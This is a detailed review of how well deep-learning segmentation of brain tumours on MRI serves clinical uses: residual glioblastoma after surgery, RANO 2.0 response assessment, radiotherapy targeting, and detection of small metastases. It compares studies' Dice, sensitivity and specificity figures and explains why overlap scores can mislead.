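Helland, Ferles and colleagues (2023) took the 0.175 mL cut-off in *Segmentation of glioblastomas in early post-operative multi-modal MRI with deep neural networks* from a 2006 trial of fluorescence-guided surgery. The cut-off is meant to keep small vessels and the brain's innermost membrane, which can also enhance, from being counted as tumour. The same research group used it again in a 2026 study, in which the software did badly.

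In that newer study, Helland and colleagues trained four versions of one network on different subsets of 423 early scans. The better versions had a Dice score of about 0.6, higher than in Luque and colleagues' study. The software identified 90 to 96% of patients with residual tumour (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 13 to 26% of patients with a complete resection (specificity). It therefore reported residual tumour in 110 to 130 of the 149 patients with a complete resection.

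About 65% of the patients had some tumour left after surgery. Even at the top of both ranges, a positive result from the software raises the probability of residual tumour only to about 70%, so the surgeon learns very little from it.

Helland and colleagues point out that the cut-off itself explains part of this. It equals 175 voxels in a brain of roughly 1.3 million, so one false voxel in 7,400 is enough to classify a complete resection as residual tumour. They also blame blood in the cavity, particularly on thick slices, and reference segmentations that left out real tumour.

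The evidence on the reference outlines comes from two neurosurgeons, who rated each of the 187 outlines from Gothenburg as high or low quality. They disagreed on 54 and agreed on the other 71%, but chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement because both rated most outlines as good. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.23, compared with 0.96 when the same surgeons rated image quality. They were judging someone else's outlines from three views of each scan, so the lower kappa doesn't show how often two experts would disagree about whether a patient has residual tumour.

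Image quality also affected Dice more than annotation quality did. Dice was about 0.13 lower on poor images and 0.07 lower on poor annotations. Networks trained only on high-quality images did badly on poor ones, which at these hospitals were mostly scans with 5 mm slices. A hospital that still uses thick slices would need software whose training included them.

### Why the 2023 software classified patients better

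The 2023 study covered 956 patients from 12 hospitals, and its abstract reports a best Dice score of 61% and a best balanced accuracy of about 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The 2026 study used the same cut-off on 423 patients from two of those hospitals and reached a balanced accuracy of only 60.5%.

The two figures in the 2023 abstract come from different networks. nnU-Net had the higher Dice scores, but its specificity in cross-validation was between 3 and 18%, depending on which scans it received. The 80% comes from AGU-Net, which had a Dice score of about 0.4. Choosing software by Dice score would therefore favour nnU-Net, even though it flagged residual tumour in nearly every patient.

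Helland and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks handle the scan. AGU-Net shrinks the whole head to 128 × 128 × 144 voxels and processes it in one pass, which loses small structures. It therefore misses some real remnants, which lowers its Dice score and sensitivity, but it also marks far fewer false specks. nnU-Net processes the scan in blocks at close to full resolution, so it detects small remnants but also marks a lot of blood and noise as tumour.

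In 2026 the group chose a network that, like nnU-Net, works in blocks, because that approach had given the best overlap. They rejected nnU-Net because of its false positives, but the replacement had nearly the same weakness. The choice of scans probably doesn't explain this, since the 2023 AGU-Net had a specificity of 71% with the same two sequences, T1 before and after contrast. Pre-training on BraTS, where remnants are larger, may have contributed, but neither study tested that.

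Results from a newer tool by the same research group make another explanation more likely. In *Automatic and standardized reporting of perioperative MRIs*, the journal version of their 2025 study, Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2026) used a similar block-based network. Its specificity was far higher at both hospitals in the 2026 Helland study, as the table below shows. If incomplete references had caused most of the false alarms, the newer tool should have produced them too.

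| Study | Network or hospital | Cut-off | Dice | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luque and colleagues | Second Norwegian hospital | 1 mL | 0.52 | 87% | About 89% |
| Helland and colleagues, 2023 | nnU-Net, two sequences | 0.175 mL | 0.53 | 99% | 18% |
| Helland and colleagues, 2023 | AGU-Net, all scans | 0.175 mL | 0.39 | 86% | 73% |
| Helland and colleagues, 2026 | Four training versions | 0.175 mL | About 0.6 | 90–96% | 13–26% |
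| Bouget and colleagues | Trondheim | 0.175 mL | 0.62 | 95% | 60% |
| Bouget and colleagues | Gothenburg | 0.175 mL | 0.47 | 77% | 85% |

The two newest studies differ in how they clean up the network's output. Helland and colleagues removed only what the network had marked outside the brain. Bouget and colleagues also deleted every separate piece smaller than 0.05 mL and every piece visible on only one slice. Suppose the network falsely marks four specks of 0.045 mL each along the cavity. Together they make 0.18 mL, which counts as residual tumour. The filter would delete all four, and the patient would correctly count as having a complete resection. However, it would also delete a real remnant made of four such pieces.

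The clean-up can't be the whole explanation, because Bouget and colleagues also had more training data and used up to four sequences. Specificity was 51% with the contrast scan alone, 64% with plain T1 added and 71% with all four. This comparison is imperfect because fewer patients had all four sequences, and 60% of those patients came from BraTS. They also reported results at the probability cut-off that worked best, which tends to make a tool look slightly better than a cut-off fixed in advance would.

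Across the rows of the table, the Dice score gives almost no indication of how well the software sorts patients. Gothenburg had a much lower Dice score than Trondheim but a slightly higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 77%. The two hospitals also need different improvements from the tool's next version, because the current one marks false remnants in Trondheim and misses real ones in Gothenburg.

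### Which errors each use can tolerate

In a clinical trial, wrong classes make the groups look more alike than they are. Call the share of positive results that are correct PPV and the share of negative results that are correct NPV. If the errors are unrelated to survival, then

$$\text{observed gap}=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

where the gap is the difference in mean survival between the groups. For Luque and colleagues' software at the second Norwegian hospital, PPV is 0.90 and NPV about 0.86, so a true gap of 4 months would shrink to about 3. For the 2026 Helland software, even the top of both ranges gives 0.70 and 0.78, and the gap would shrink to about 2 months. That software would also put only about 50 of the 423 patients in the complete-resection group, when 149 belong there. Helland and colleagues themselves warn that the low specificity could make such software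 unsuitable for sorting trial patients.

Automatic volumes can lose prognostic information even without a cut-off. *Prognostic value of manual versus automatic methods for assessing extents of resection* (Majewska, Holden Helland and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automatic volumes from 12 hospitals. The automatic volumes came from Raidionics, free software that also includes Bouget and colleagues' networks. The hazard ratio, which measures how much the death rate rises with each unit of residual volume, was 1.051 for manual volumes and 1.019 for automatic ones.

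If the unit is a millilitre, a 5 mL remnant is associated with a 28% higher death rate when measured manually and a 10% higher rate when measured automatically. The confidence intervals for the hazard ratios per unit (1.034 to 1.067 and 1.007 to 1.030) don't overlap, but Majewska and colleagues call the prognostic properties comparable because the statistical models fitted the data about equally well. Either random measurement errors or consistent overestimation by the software would weaken the association in this way, though consistent overestimation would do less harm to prediction. In either case, a formula derived from manual volumes should not be used with automatic ones.

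Current research mostly avoids the problem by correcting the outlines. Johnstad and colleagues corrected Raidionics outlines by hand before assigning classes. In *Evaluation of sex differences in survival among glioblastoma patients* (2025), a neuroradiologist reviewed the software's outlines before the researchers split patients at 1 mL. These studies show that software can save work on the initial outlines, but not that its uncorrected volumes are reliable.

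When clinicians use the software to check their own reading of a scan, high sensitivity matters most. Helland and colleagues suggest that the software could help clinicians notice remnants they would otherwise miss. They show two cases in which it found more tumour than the annotator had drawn, and a neurosurgeon had independently judged those annotations too small. But if the software flags tumour in three-quarters of patients with a clean scan, radiologists will probably learn to ignore it.

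A surgeon planning a second operation needs to know where the remaining tumour is, as well as whether any remains. Bouget and colleagues counted a remnant as detected at a Dice score of 0.001. When they required 0.5, the number of patients with a detected remnant fell from 1,314 to 1,119. In the other 195 patients, the software was right that tumour remained, but its outline matched the reference poorly. Some of those outlines may differ from the reference only along the edges, as Bouget and colleagues point out, and others may mark mostly the wrong tissue. The patient would be classified as having residual tumour in both cases, so the surgeon has to compare the outline with the plain and contrast T1 scans before deciding to operate.

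## Tumour growth and response over time

After radiotherapy, a patient with glioblastoma has an MRI every two or three months, and doctors compare each scan with earlier ones to judge whether the treatment is working. The comparison depends on two outlines of the tumour, so it includes the errors of both. In a small tumour, those errors can be larger than the change that counts as growth.

### How RANO 2.0 classes a follow-up scan

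The RANO group published its current response criteria in 2023 as *RANO 2.0*. A 2025 review that explains them to radiologists has the same short title. The criteria are meant for all glioma trials. In glioblastoma, they are based only on the enhancing tumour, except in trials of drugs that act on blood vessels. The baseline is the scan three to five weeks after radiotherapy, so the early postoperative scan now mainly shows how much tumour the surgeon removed.

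The standard measurement is two-dimensional. As *Evaluating automated longitudinal tumor measurements for glioblastoma response assessment* describes, a radiologist finds the longest diameter of the enhancing tumour on a slice, then the longest diameter at right angles to it, and multiplies the two. If a patient has several lesions, RANO 2.0 uses the sum of the products for two or three target lesions. Researchers may use volumes instead, but they have to choose one method for the whole trial in advance.

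| Class | Change in area | Change in volume | Compared with | Steroid dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | All enhancing tumour gone | All enhancing tumour gone | Baseline | None, or replacement doses only |
| Partial response | Down by 50% or more | Down by 65% or more | Baseline | No higher than at baseline |
| Stable disease | Anything between | Anything between | | No higher than at baseline |
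| Progression | Up by 25% or more | Up by 40% or more | Smallest measurement so far | Stable or rising |

A response must last at least four weeks, and the patient must not be getting worse. Clear clinical decline or a new lesion can also count as progression. If a tumour keeps its shape, its area grows with the square of its diameter and its volume with the cube, so the area and volume thresholds match. A 25% increase in area corresponds to a 40% increase in volume (1.25^1.5 = 1.40), and a 50% decrease in area corresponds to a 65% decrease in volume (0.5^1.5 = 0.35). Both progression thresholds correspond to an increase in diameter of only about 12%.

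The July 2026 review of glioma software by Slachta and colleagues attributes different thresholds to RANO 2.0, with progression at a 50% increase in enhancing volume and partial response at a 50% decrease. By those figures, a tumour that grew from 2.0 to 2.9 mL would be stable, but the actual criteria class it as progression. One that shrank from 2.0 to 0.9 mL would be responding, but the criteria class it as stable. The review also describes volume as the primary endpoint, whereas the criteria keep the two-dimensional measurement as primary because studies had not shown a conclusive benefit from volumes.

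The criteria also set a minimum size. A lesion is *measurable* if it has clear edges and both diameters are at least 10 mm on one slice, or, for volumes, if it extends at least 1 cm in all three directions. On thick slices the minimum rises to twice the combined slice thickness and gap, so 5 mm slices with 1.5 mm gaps need a 13 mm lesion. Tumour around a surgical cavity is non-measurable unless it includes a nodule of at least 10 × 10 mm, so the surgeon's 0.4 mL strip along the cavity wall would not be measurable. A patient with only non-measurable tumour can't be classed as responding, even if the treatment works.

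The threshold for smaller lesions is in millimetres instead of percentages. They count as progressing only once they have grown by at least 5 mm in both directions and reached 10 × 10 mm. A lesion that grows from 4 to 9 mm across has more than ten times its original volume but doesn't qualify. This reduces false alarms about tiny lesions but delays the diagnosis of progression when the growth is real.

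### Apparent growth in a stable tumour

The size limit removes the smallest lesions, but a measurable tumour can still be small enough for ordinary errors to matter. If a tumour has a true volume of 1 mL on both scans, but the software measures 0.8 mL and then 1.3 mL, the tumour appears to have grown by 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, well past the 40% threshold. On a 20 mL tumour, the same errors would give 19.8 and 20.3 mL, an apparent growth of 2.5%. These errors would make any stable tumour smaller than about 1.45 mL appear to have progressed.

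A 1 mL ball grows by 40% in volume when its surface moves outwards by 0.7 mm, which is less than the width of a voxel. The surface of a 20 mL ball has to move 2 mm for the same percentage growth.

People have the same problem, because the 40% threshold is just above the 35.2% at which *Progressive disease in glioblastoma* treated a change in one rater's measurements as real. Diameters are no more reliable, since measuring a 10 × 10 mm lesion as 11 × 11.5 mm on the next scan gives a 27% increase in area. In lower-grade gliomas, *Evaluation of RANO Criteria for the Assessment of Tumor Progression* found that manual measurements under the RANO criteria had only slight to moderate reproducibility and agreed poorly with volumes. RANO 2.0 notes that measurement errors are magnified in small tumours, and suggests continuing treatment and scanning again if a change is equivocal.

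### Constant errors and errors that shift

Slachta and colleagues argue that random errors may have little effect on response classes because they average out over a series of scans, while systematic errors are much more of a problem because they push the volumes in one direction. Their examples of systematic error include software that always draws the enhancing rim too small, and software that behaves differently when there is blood or when steroids change the enhancement. The table shows how differently these errors affect the percentage change for a 1 mL tumour.

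| Error | Apparent change if the tumour is stable | Apparent change if it really grew by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 20% low on both scans | 0% | +40% |
| Edge 1 mm too far in on both scans | 0% | +49% |
| Includes the same 0.3 mL vessel on both scans | 0% | +31% |
| Reads 20% low, then 15% high | +44% | +101% |
| Reads 15% high, then 20% low | −30% | −3% |

A proportional error that is the same in both scans cancels completely, because it multiplies both volumes by the same number. The 1 mm edge error and the vessel don't cancel completely, so they can make a call of progression earlier or later, but none of the constant errors makes a stable tumour appear to grow. The errors in the last two rows are more dangerous because they change between scans, which can make a stable tumour appear to progress or hide real progression. Because these errors are proportional, they matter just as much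 in large tumours.

Segmentation error can change between scans for ordinary reasons. A later scan may be done on a different scanner or with thicker slices, which is why RANO 2.0 recommends using the same scanner throughout a trial, or at least the same magnet strength. Blood from surgery may also be present on one scan and gone by the next.

Drugs are harder to allow for because they change the brightness of the tissue itself. *Clinical and radiographic prognostic factors in recurrent contrast-enhancing IDH-mutant gliomas* (Le, Sanvito and colleagues, 2026) followed 97 patients on bevacizumab, which makes tumour vessels less leaky. Their gliomas had an IDH mutation, which distinguishes them from glioblastoma. Enhancing volume fell by an average of 57% by the first follow-up scan, about six weeks into treatment. Tumours later progressed in 83 patients. In 32 of them, the progression was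 outside the enhancing region, so even a perfect outline of the enhancing tumour would not have shown it.

Contrary to the review's claim, a constant error does little harm to a measurement of change, and random errors can cause false results. Doctors decide after each scan, so they often have no repeat readings to average. If every reading of a stable tumour has an independent random error of about 15%, a second reading will exceed the first by at least 40% about 6% of the time. RANO 2.0 compares each scan with the smallest earlier reading, which is likely to be too low, so the risk of false progression increases with the number of scans. With two earlier readings, the risk is about 10%.

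The claim holds for errors that change with treatment, especially in trials. Random errors make a difference between two groups of patients harder to detect. But if the drug alters the enhancement or the software's behaviour in everyone who takes it, the trial can show a benefit that doesn't exist, and adding patients won't correct it.

### Pseudoprogression

The enhancing region can grow when the tumour doesn't. Radiotherapy and chemotherapy can make blood vessels leak, so more tissue brightens after contrast, and later the brightness fades or stops spreading. This is called *pseudoprogression*, and RANO 2.0 reports that it occurs in up to 30 to 40% of glioblastoma patients in the first 12 weeks after chemoradiotherapy. Software that outlines the bright tissue correctly will report growth, and so will a radiologist who measures it by hand.

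In *A Bayesian deep segmentation framework for glioblastoma tumor segmentation using follow-up MRIs*, Kabir, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on follow-up scans from 311 patients, all taken after radiotherapy. It reached a Dice score of 0.90 for enhancing tissue, far above the scores on early postoperative scans, although the test set was only a tenth of the data. Even a perfect score would not show whether a tumour had progressed, because the annotators labelled enhancement whatever its cause. The label could include growing tumour, tissue that had lost its blood supply around the time of surgery, or tissue killed by radiation.

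More scans help more than better outlines. If a scan in the first 12 weeks suggests progression and the patient is well, RANO 2.0 requires a second scan at least four weeks later. The radiology guide, also titled *RANO 2.0*, calls the first finding preliminary progression. The second scan confirms it only if the tumour has grown by a further 40% in volume or 25% in area. This rule also catches many measurement errors, because a reading that was too high by chance will usually fall on the next scan, and a jump caused by a new scanner won't recur on the same machine. However, if a tumour really grows by 30% in volume between the two scans, the rule would not confirm progression.

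The 12-week limit comes from a comparison of over 1,000 patients in which confirmation scans were helpful only in the first three months. A smaller study in Innsbruck suggests that this may be too short. Heugenhauser, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma*, measured tumour volumes semi-automatically in 137 patients. They found pseudoprogression in 24, but only 4 cases appeared in the first 12 weeks after radiotherapy, and the median was 19 weeks. They think irregular scanning in the earlier years delayed some diagnoses. They also diagnosed pseudoprogression when a tumour did not grow by a further 40%, so some of the 24 patients may have had slowly growing tumours. Those 24 lived a median of 23.3 months, against 19.6 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

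For the same patients and scans from Innsbruck, the median time to progression was 7.9 months under the original RANO criteria, 9.7 under RANO 2.0, and 11.3 under an intermediate version that requires confirmation at any time. The later dates also correlated better with survival (0.66 for RANO 2.0 and 0.70 for the intermediate version, against 0.50 for the original criteria), though some of that is expected because a later date of progression is closer to the date of death.

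Tissue samples also have limited reliability here. RANO 2.0 lists perfusion MRI, which measures blood flow, and amino acid PET as possible aids that still need validation.

### How repeatable the software is

The most favourable figures come from AutoRANO, a 2019 program that outlines a glioma and then calculates its diameters and volume. Its developers used 843 scans from before surgery and 713 follow-up scans from 54 patients with glioblastoma. Some patients had two baseline scans, and Slachta and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.991 between the repeated enhancing volumes. Agreement with manual volumes was 0.915 to 0.965. Agreement on change over time was 0.917 to 0.966 for volumes and 0.850 for diameters. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* adds that the program's two-dimensional measurements were often larger than the manual ones. This kind of constant error mostly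 cancels when change is calculated.

Large tumours dominate these coefficients, as they do with the Copenhagen volumes. If the standard deviation of volume between patients is 15 mL, an intraclass correlation of 0.991 still allows a typical error of about 1.4 mL in a single reading, more than the volume of a 1 mL tumour.

The same caution applies to *Feasibility of deep learning-based tumor segmentation for target delineation and response assessment*, where two people who outlined the same grade 4 gliomas had an intraclass correlation of only 0.65 for enhancing volume. HD-GLIO missed small lesions in Copenhagen, but its intraclass correlations with these two people were 0.90 and 0.95. Kabir and colleagues cite earlier work in which another program, BraTumIA, failed to measure enhancing tumour accurately on scans taken two days apart.

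In *GlioMODA*, Canisius, Buchner and colleagues (2026) trained networks for hospitals that don't always acquire all four sequences. With only the contrast T1 and FLAIR scans, the median difference from the expert enhancing volume was 0.055 mL over 219 test patients. This shows that the software has little overall bias, but the errors in individual patients could still be large, since overestimates and underestimates cancel.

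All 219 scans were from before surgery, so the study has no treated remnants and no measurements of change. The network also did much worse when Canisius and colleagues counted separate pieces of enhancing tumour, averaging 0.62 on a scale where 1 means that it found every piece and drew no false ones. Networks that were not given contrast scans scored 0.66 to 0.67, probably because they drew fewer specks. Slachta and colleagues describe GlioMODA as one of the first tools explicitly aligned with RANO 2.0, but this means only that it produces volumes from the sequences that the criteria use.

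Measuring tumour volume is only one step towards assigning a response class. Citing a systematic review of 20 studies, Slachta and colleagues report that by November 2024 nobody had tested an automated tool against RANO 2.0. *Automated RANO 2.0-Aligned Response Assessment for Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* (Siakallis and Bisdas, 2026), published in October 2026, describes such a test. Siakallis and Bisdas wrote software that assigned response classes using tumour outlines that another program had already produced for a public set of follow-up scans from one hospital. A neuroradiologist first removed 57 scans with plainly wrong outlines, such as those that marked the choroid plexus as tumour.

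In the 84 remaining scans that had expert diameters, the software's area typically differed from the expert's by 37%, more than the 25% change that defines progression. Some of that difference was constant from scan to scan, so it cancelled when scans were compared. In 22 of 31 pairs of consecutive scans, the software and the expert agreed on whether the tumour had grown, shrunk or stayed stable by the RANO thresholds.

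The software did much worse on response classes, agreeing with the experts on 48% of 318 scans from 75 patients. It never reported a partial response or stable disease, although the experts reported one or the other 107 times. It called a complete response in 133 scans because no enhancing tumour met its rules for size and shape, which made the total zero. Many of these cases were probably small remnants that the software left out of the total. In 32 of the 133, the total had also been zero at baseline, and RANO 2.0 would class such patients as stable at best.

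Evidence is mixed on how well automated response assessment predicts survival. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* reports that response classes from software predicted survival significantly better than RANO assessments did. Siakallis and Bisdas cite a more recent system for which the radiologists' reading was still the better predictor. In the bevacizumab study, patients with a response by RANO 2.0 volumes had a 57% lower death rate after adjustment for other factors. This comparison favours responders, because a patient had to live long enough to have two scans showing the response. People had also checked and edited the software's outlines, and every tumour was measurable at the start, so the result doesn't extend to small remnants.

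### New lesions

A new lesion that measures at least 10 × 10 mm can count as progression, however little it adds to the total tumour volume. A spherical lesion of that size has a volume of 0.52 mL and would add less than 2% to a 30 mL tumour, but it can end the patient's participation in a trial. In the first 12 weeks after radiotherapy, under RANO 2.0, the new lesion is instead added to the total, and progression is not judged until the confirmation scan.

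Many patients can progress only in this way or through growth of tumour too small to measure. In Innsbruck, 120 of the 137 patients had no visible enhancing tumour after surgery, so they had no starting measurement from which to calculate a percentage. Kabir and colleagues note that recurrence often appears as small lesions.

For these patients, finding the lesion matters much more than outlining it accurately. If the lesion is 14 mm across and the software draws it as 12 mm, the Dice score drops to about 0.77 but the class stays the same. If the software misses it, the patient wrongly counts as stable. The outline matters only near the 10 mm limit for measurable lesions, where half a millimetre on each side separates a 9 mm lesion from a 10 mm one. Clean-up filters are less of a worry here than after surgery, because a 10 mm lesion has about ten times the volume of the 0.05 mL limit that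 Bouget and colleagues used.

Siakallis and Bisdas provide the only detailed figures on detection. The experts reported a new lesion on 84 of 506 scans, and the software flagged 56 of them (67%). It also flagged 195 scans where the experts had reported none, so only 22% of its flags matched an expert's finding. All 185 of its progression calls came from new-lesion flags. When Siakallis and Bisdas switched off the new-lesion rule, agreement with the experts on the response class fell from 48% to 26%. This drop doesn't establish that the flags were useful, because the experts had called progression on 185 of the 318 scans, and software that calls progression often will often agree with them, whether or not it has found the right lesion.

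Some of the false flags may come from the outlines. The software treats pieces of enhancing tissue as separate lesions if they lie far enough apart. If the outline includes a thin bridge between two nodules on one scan but omits it on the next, the software may label one of the nodules as new. A gap of a few voxels, which would hardly change the Dice score or the volume, could change the classification from stable disease to progression. Siakallis and Bisdas could not determine how often this happened because they had no record of which lesion each expert had in mind.

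Some flags may also have been early detections. Of the 62 first disagreements with a later scan, the other side later reported a new lesion in 38. But most patients with glioblastoma eventually develop one, and nobody checked whether it was the same lesion. Within 24 weeks, the other side had reported a new lesion in only 20 of all 74 first disagreements.

Even a correctly detected lesion can lead to the wrong conclusion. Heugenhauser and colleagues describe a patient with a new lesion smaller than 1 mL, more than 12 weeks after radiotherapy. Under RANO 2.0, this counted as progression and needed no confirmation scan. The tumour volume had fallen by the next scan and was stable on the one after.

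## Radiotherapy and radiosurgery targets

Response assessment reduces a tumour outline to a volume or a diameter, but radiotherapy uses the outline itself, because the planned dose follows its position and shape. An outline with the right volume in the wrong place is therefore a serious error. However, radiation oncologists usually enlarge the outline before planning the dose, and in glioblastoma they enlarge it so much that many errors that lower a Dice score no longer matter.

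### From the outline to the treated volume

The *gross tumour volume* (GTV) is the outline of what the oncologist can see. After surgery for glioblastoma, it covers the cavity and any remaining enhancing tumour. Oncologists add a margin for tumour cells too sparse to show on the scan, then trim the result at natural barriers to the tumour's spread to get the *clinical target volume* (CTV). They add a second, smaller margin for slight differences in the patient's position between sessions to get the *planning target volume* (PTV), which the beams must cover.

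For glioblastoma, the 2023 guideline of the European radiotherapy and neuro-oncology societies (ESTRO and EANO) recommends a CTV margin of 15 mm, according to *Recurrence distance analysis for clinical target volume optimization in glioblastoma*. The 2021 protocol of a German trial, *Glioblastoma radiotherapy using Intensity modulated Radiotherapy (IMRT) or proton Radiotherapy*, specifies 15 to 20 mm for the CTV and another 3 mm for the PTV. North American groups generally treat in two phases, the first of which also covers the swelling seen on FLAIR, according to *A Comparative Study of Five Target Volume Definitions for Radiotherapy*.

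The bright line on the scan taken the day after surgery hardly changes the radiation target, because the GTV includes the cavity. If the software leaves out a line 1 mm thick, the nearby edge of the CTV moves inwards by 1 mm, and the line still lies 14 mm inside the CTV. However, the same omission could move the patient into a different RANO class.

Some hospitals use smaller margins to spare healthy brain. The hospital in *Reduced Clinical Target Volume Margins in Glioblastoma* used margins of 10 to 14 mm for selected patients. In an earlier retrospective comparison of 161 patients by Paulsson and colleagues, the tumour came back inside the treated field in 79% of patients with a 5 mm margin, 77% with 10 mm and 87% with 15 to 20 mm. The differences were not statistically significant, but the three groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

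Radiosurgery gives a high dose of radiation in one or a few sessions. It is the treatment of choice for most patients with brain metastases, according to *BEAMSTER*, a 2026 dataset of such patients. Metastases usually have clear edges, so oncologists commonly add a margin of only 0 to 2 mm, mainly to allow for positioning errors. *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites one comparison in which a 1 mm margin controlled the treated metastases better than no margin, without significantly more toxicity.

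### One outline error under different margins

Suppose a metastasis is a ball with a radius of 5 mm (0.52 mL), and the software's outline is 1 mm too small all round. Its radius is then 4 mm, and

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\times4^3}{4^3+5^3}=0.68,\qquad \text{share of tumour outside}=\frac{5^3-4^3}{5^3}=49\%$$

With no margin, about half of the tumour lies outside the target. The dose falls off over a few millimetres, so this outer layer gets some dose, but less than prescribed. With a 1 mm margin, the target has a radius of 5 mm and covers the whole tumour.

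The 1 mm margin was meant to allow for positioning error, but the outline error has used it up. If the patient's head is also 1 mm out of place, 15% of the tumour falls outside the target. With a correct outline, the same margin would have kept the whole tumour inside.

A 15 mm margin almost removes the effect of the outline error, because the target's radius is then 19 mm instead of 20 mm, which gives a Dice score of 0.92. Real outlines show the same pattern. In *Evaluation of variability in target volume delineation for newly diagnosed glioblastoma* (2015), Korean radiation oncologists agreed moderately on the GTV and substantially on the CTV.

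A margin only enlarges what someone has drawn, so it covers an unmarked lesion only if that lesion lies close to a marked one. A missed nodule 10 mm from a glioblastoma cavity still gets the full dose, but a missed metastasis on the other side of the brain gets almost none, whatever the margin. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (2023) lists further interventions, treatment delays and higher costs as consequences of missing a radiosurgery target.

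### When overlap predicts dose

To measure what an outline error does to the dose, researchers make one treatment plan from the expert's outline and another from the software's, then compare the doses. Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022) did this in *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans* for stray islands, pieces of false tumour that software sometimes marks away from the real one. They trained five networks on 80 glioblastoma patients in Bern, then tested each network and a majority vote of the five on 20 others.

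The outlines of tumour and swelling for these 20 patients contained 1,887 islands in all. Poel and colleagues merged the two outlines and added a 3 mm margin, which left 137 islands, presumably because most of the others had joined the main target. Of the 120 final targets, 56 still had at least one island, and the islands lay 38.5 mm from the main target on average.

For five of these targets, they made one plan with the island and one without it, adjusting the two versions of each target to have the same Dice score against the expert's. Without the island, the share of points where the dose matched the expert's plan (to within 3% of the prescribed dose and 3 mm) was 10.5% higher on average, and 19.9% higher in one patient. The extra dose in the plans with the island went to healthy tissue, mainly between the island and the tumour.

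The island had no visible effect on coverage of the real tumour. Coverage was closer to that of the expert's plan when the software's target matched the expert's more closely. Five patients are too few to show how often an island does harm, but these cases do show that two targets with the same Dice score can lead to different doses to healthy brain.

Poel and colleagues also drew artificial islands on one patient's scan. The planning program ignored those smaller than about 10 voxels (0.01 mL), because leaving them untreated hardly changed the plan's score.

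Software also outlines the healthy organs that a plan must spare, and for these organs the link between overlap and dose is often weak. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, a 2026 study of pelvic radiotherapy, average Dice scores for the organs ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, yet most dose differences were within 1 Gy. The bowel had one of the larger differences despite a Dice score of 0.91. Its outline averaged almost 3 litres, so ending it slightly too high or too low barely changes the overlap, but the missing slices can be the ones nearest the target.

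Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dosimetric impact of deep learning-based auto-segmentation of organs at risk*, planned treatment for 20 patients with nasopharyngeal or rectal cancer using organ outlines from two programs. Most doses did not differ significantly from those with expert outlines, and for most organs the geometric scores had little or no correlation with the dose differences. The 2026 review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains that this is because a small error where the dose changes steeply can matter a great deal, while a large error in an area of low, even dose may not matter.

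Small contour errors can matter for small organs near a brain tumour, because a shift of a millimetre or two is large compared with the organ and the dose around it can change steeply. In *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation* (2024), the near-maximum dose to the tear glands changed by 25 to 143%, depending on the software, and the dose to the optic nerves by 9 to 20%. The dose to the other organs changed by 1 to 12%.

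Dose limits create the same difficulty as RANO's volume cut-offs. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (2026) covers 29 organs, and 88.1% of the structures were within 5% of the expert's dose and volume results. Even so, 24.6% of the dose-limit breaches appeared only with the software's outlines, while 1.7% appeared only with the manual ones. A planner who trusted the software's outline might therefore reduce the dose to a tumour to protect an organ that was within its limit.

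When the software has drawn one connected region, Dice is a reasonable guide to how well the planned dose covers the tumour, though not always a close one. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* summarises work by Rigaud and colleagues, who found only weak to moderate correlations between Dice and target coverage in cervical cancer. Dice is a poor guide to the dose in healthy tissue, because that dose depends on where the error lies.

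### Finding small metastases

In radiosurgery the oncologist treats each metastasis separately, so the software must first find each one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep learning‐based methods for automatic detection and segmentation*, trained eight networks on public scans and tested them on 372 other patients with 2,302 metastases. The table shows the share of these metastases that the two most sensitive networks found. Its Dice column covers three networks.

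| Diameter | Metastases | U-Mamba (Bot) | nnU-Net | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 mm | 469 | 50.5% | 47.1% | 0.39–0.40 |
| 3 to 6 mm | 921 | 79.7% | 75.7% | 0.47–0.50 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 349 | 88.5% | 89.4% | 0.67 at best |
| Over 9 mm | 563 | Over 93% | Over 93% | Over 0.75 (above 12 mm) |

U-Mamba marked an average of 2.46 false lesions per patient, and nnU-Net marked 2.03. The standard deviations were about twice these averages, so a few patients must have had many more false lesions. U-Mamba missed roughly 470 metastases, about 420 of which were smaller than 6 mm.

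Unlike Dice, surface Dice with a 1 mm tolerance did not depend on metastasis size and stayed above 0.85 throughout. This suggests that a 1 mm margin would cover most outline errors. But the test is lenient for the smallest metastases, because 1 mm is at least two-thirds of their radius. The score also leaves out missed metastases. nnU-Net missed 23% of them, so its average could not have exceeded 0.77 if each miss had counted as zero, but Xu and colleagues report 0.877.

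Other studies also calculate Dice only for detected metastases, including *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm* (2023), which evaluates a commercial radiosurgery tool. Missed lesions are also hard to see in scores for the whole scan. In *Effect of Anatomic Contextual Information on the Performance* (2026), two networks had median Dice scores of 0.75 and 0.79 per scan, but only 0.32 and 0.44 per lesion.

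People miss small metastases too. In *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* (2025), two readers found an average of 69% of metastases under 5 mm on standard images, and one found only 56%. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* (2026), software found 66% of those under 5 mm and 91.3% of larger ones. The two studies used different patients, scans and reference outlines, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that software is much worse than a radiologist at finding metastases this small.

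The same 2026 study reports that 92.4% of the software's marks were real lesions. That figure excludes 41 of the 82 apparent false lesions, which the researchers decided deserved a second look from a neuroradiologist. If all 82 count as false, the share is 86%.

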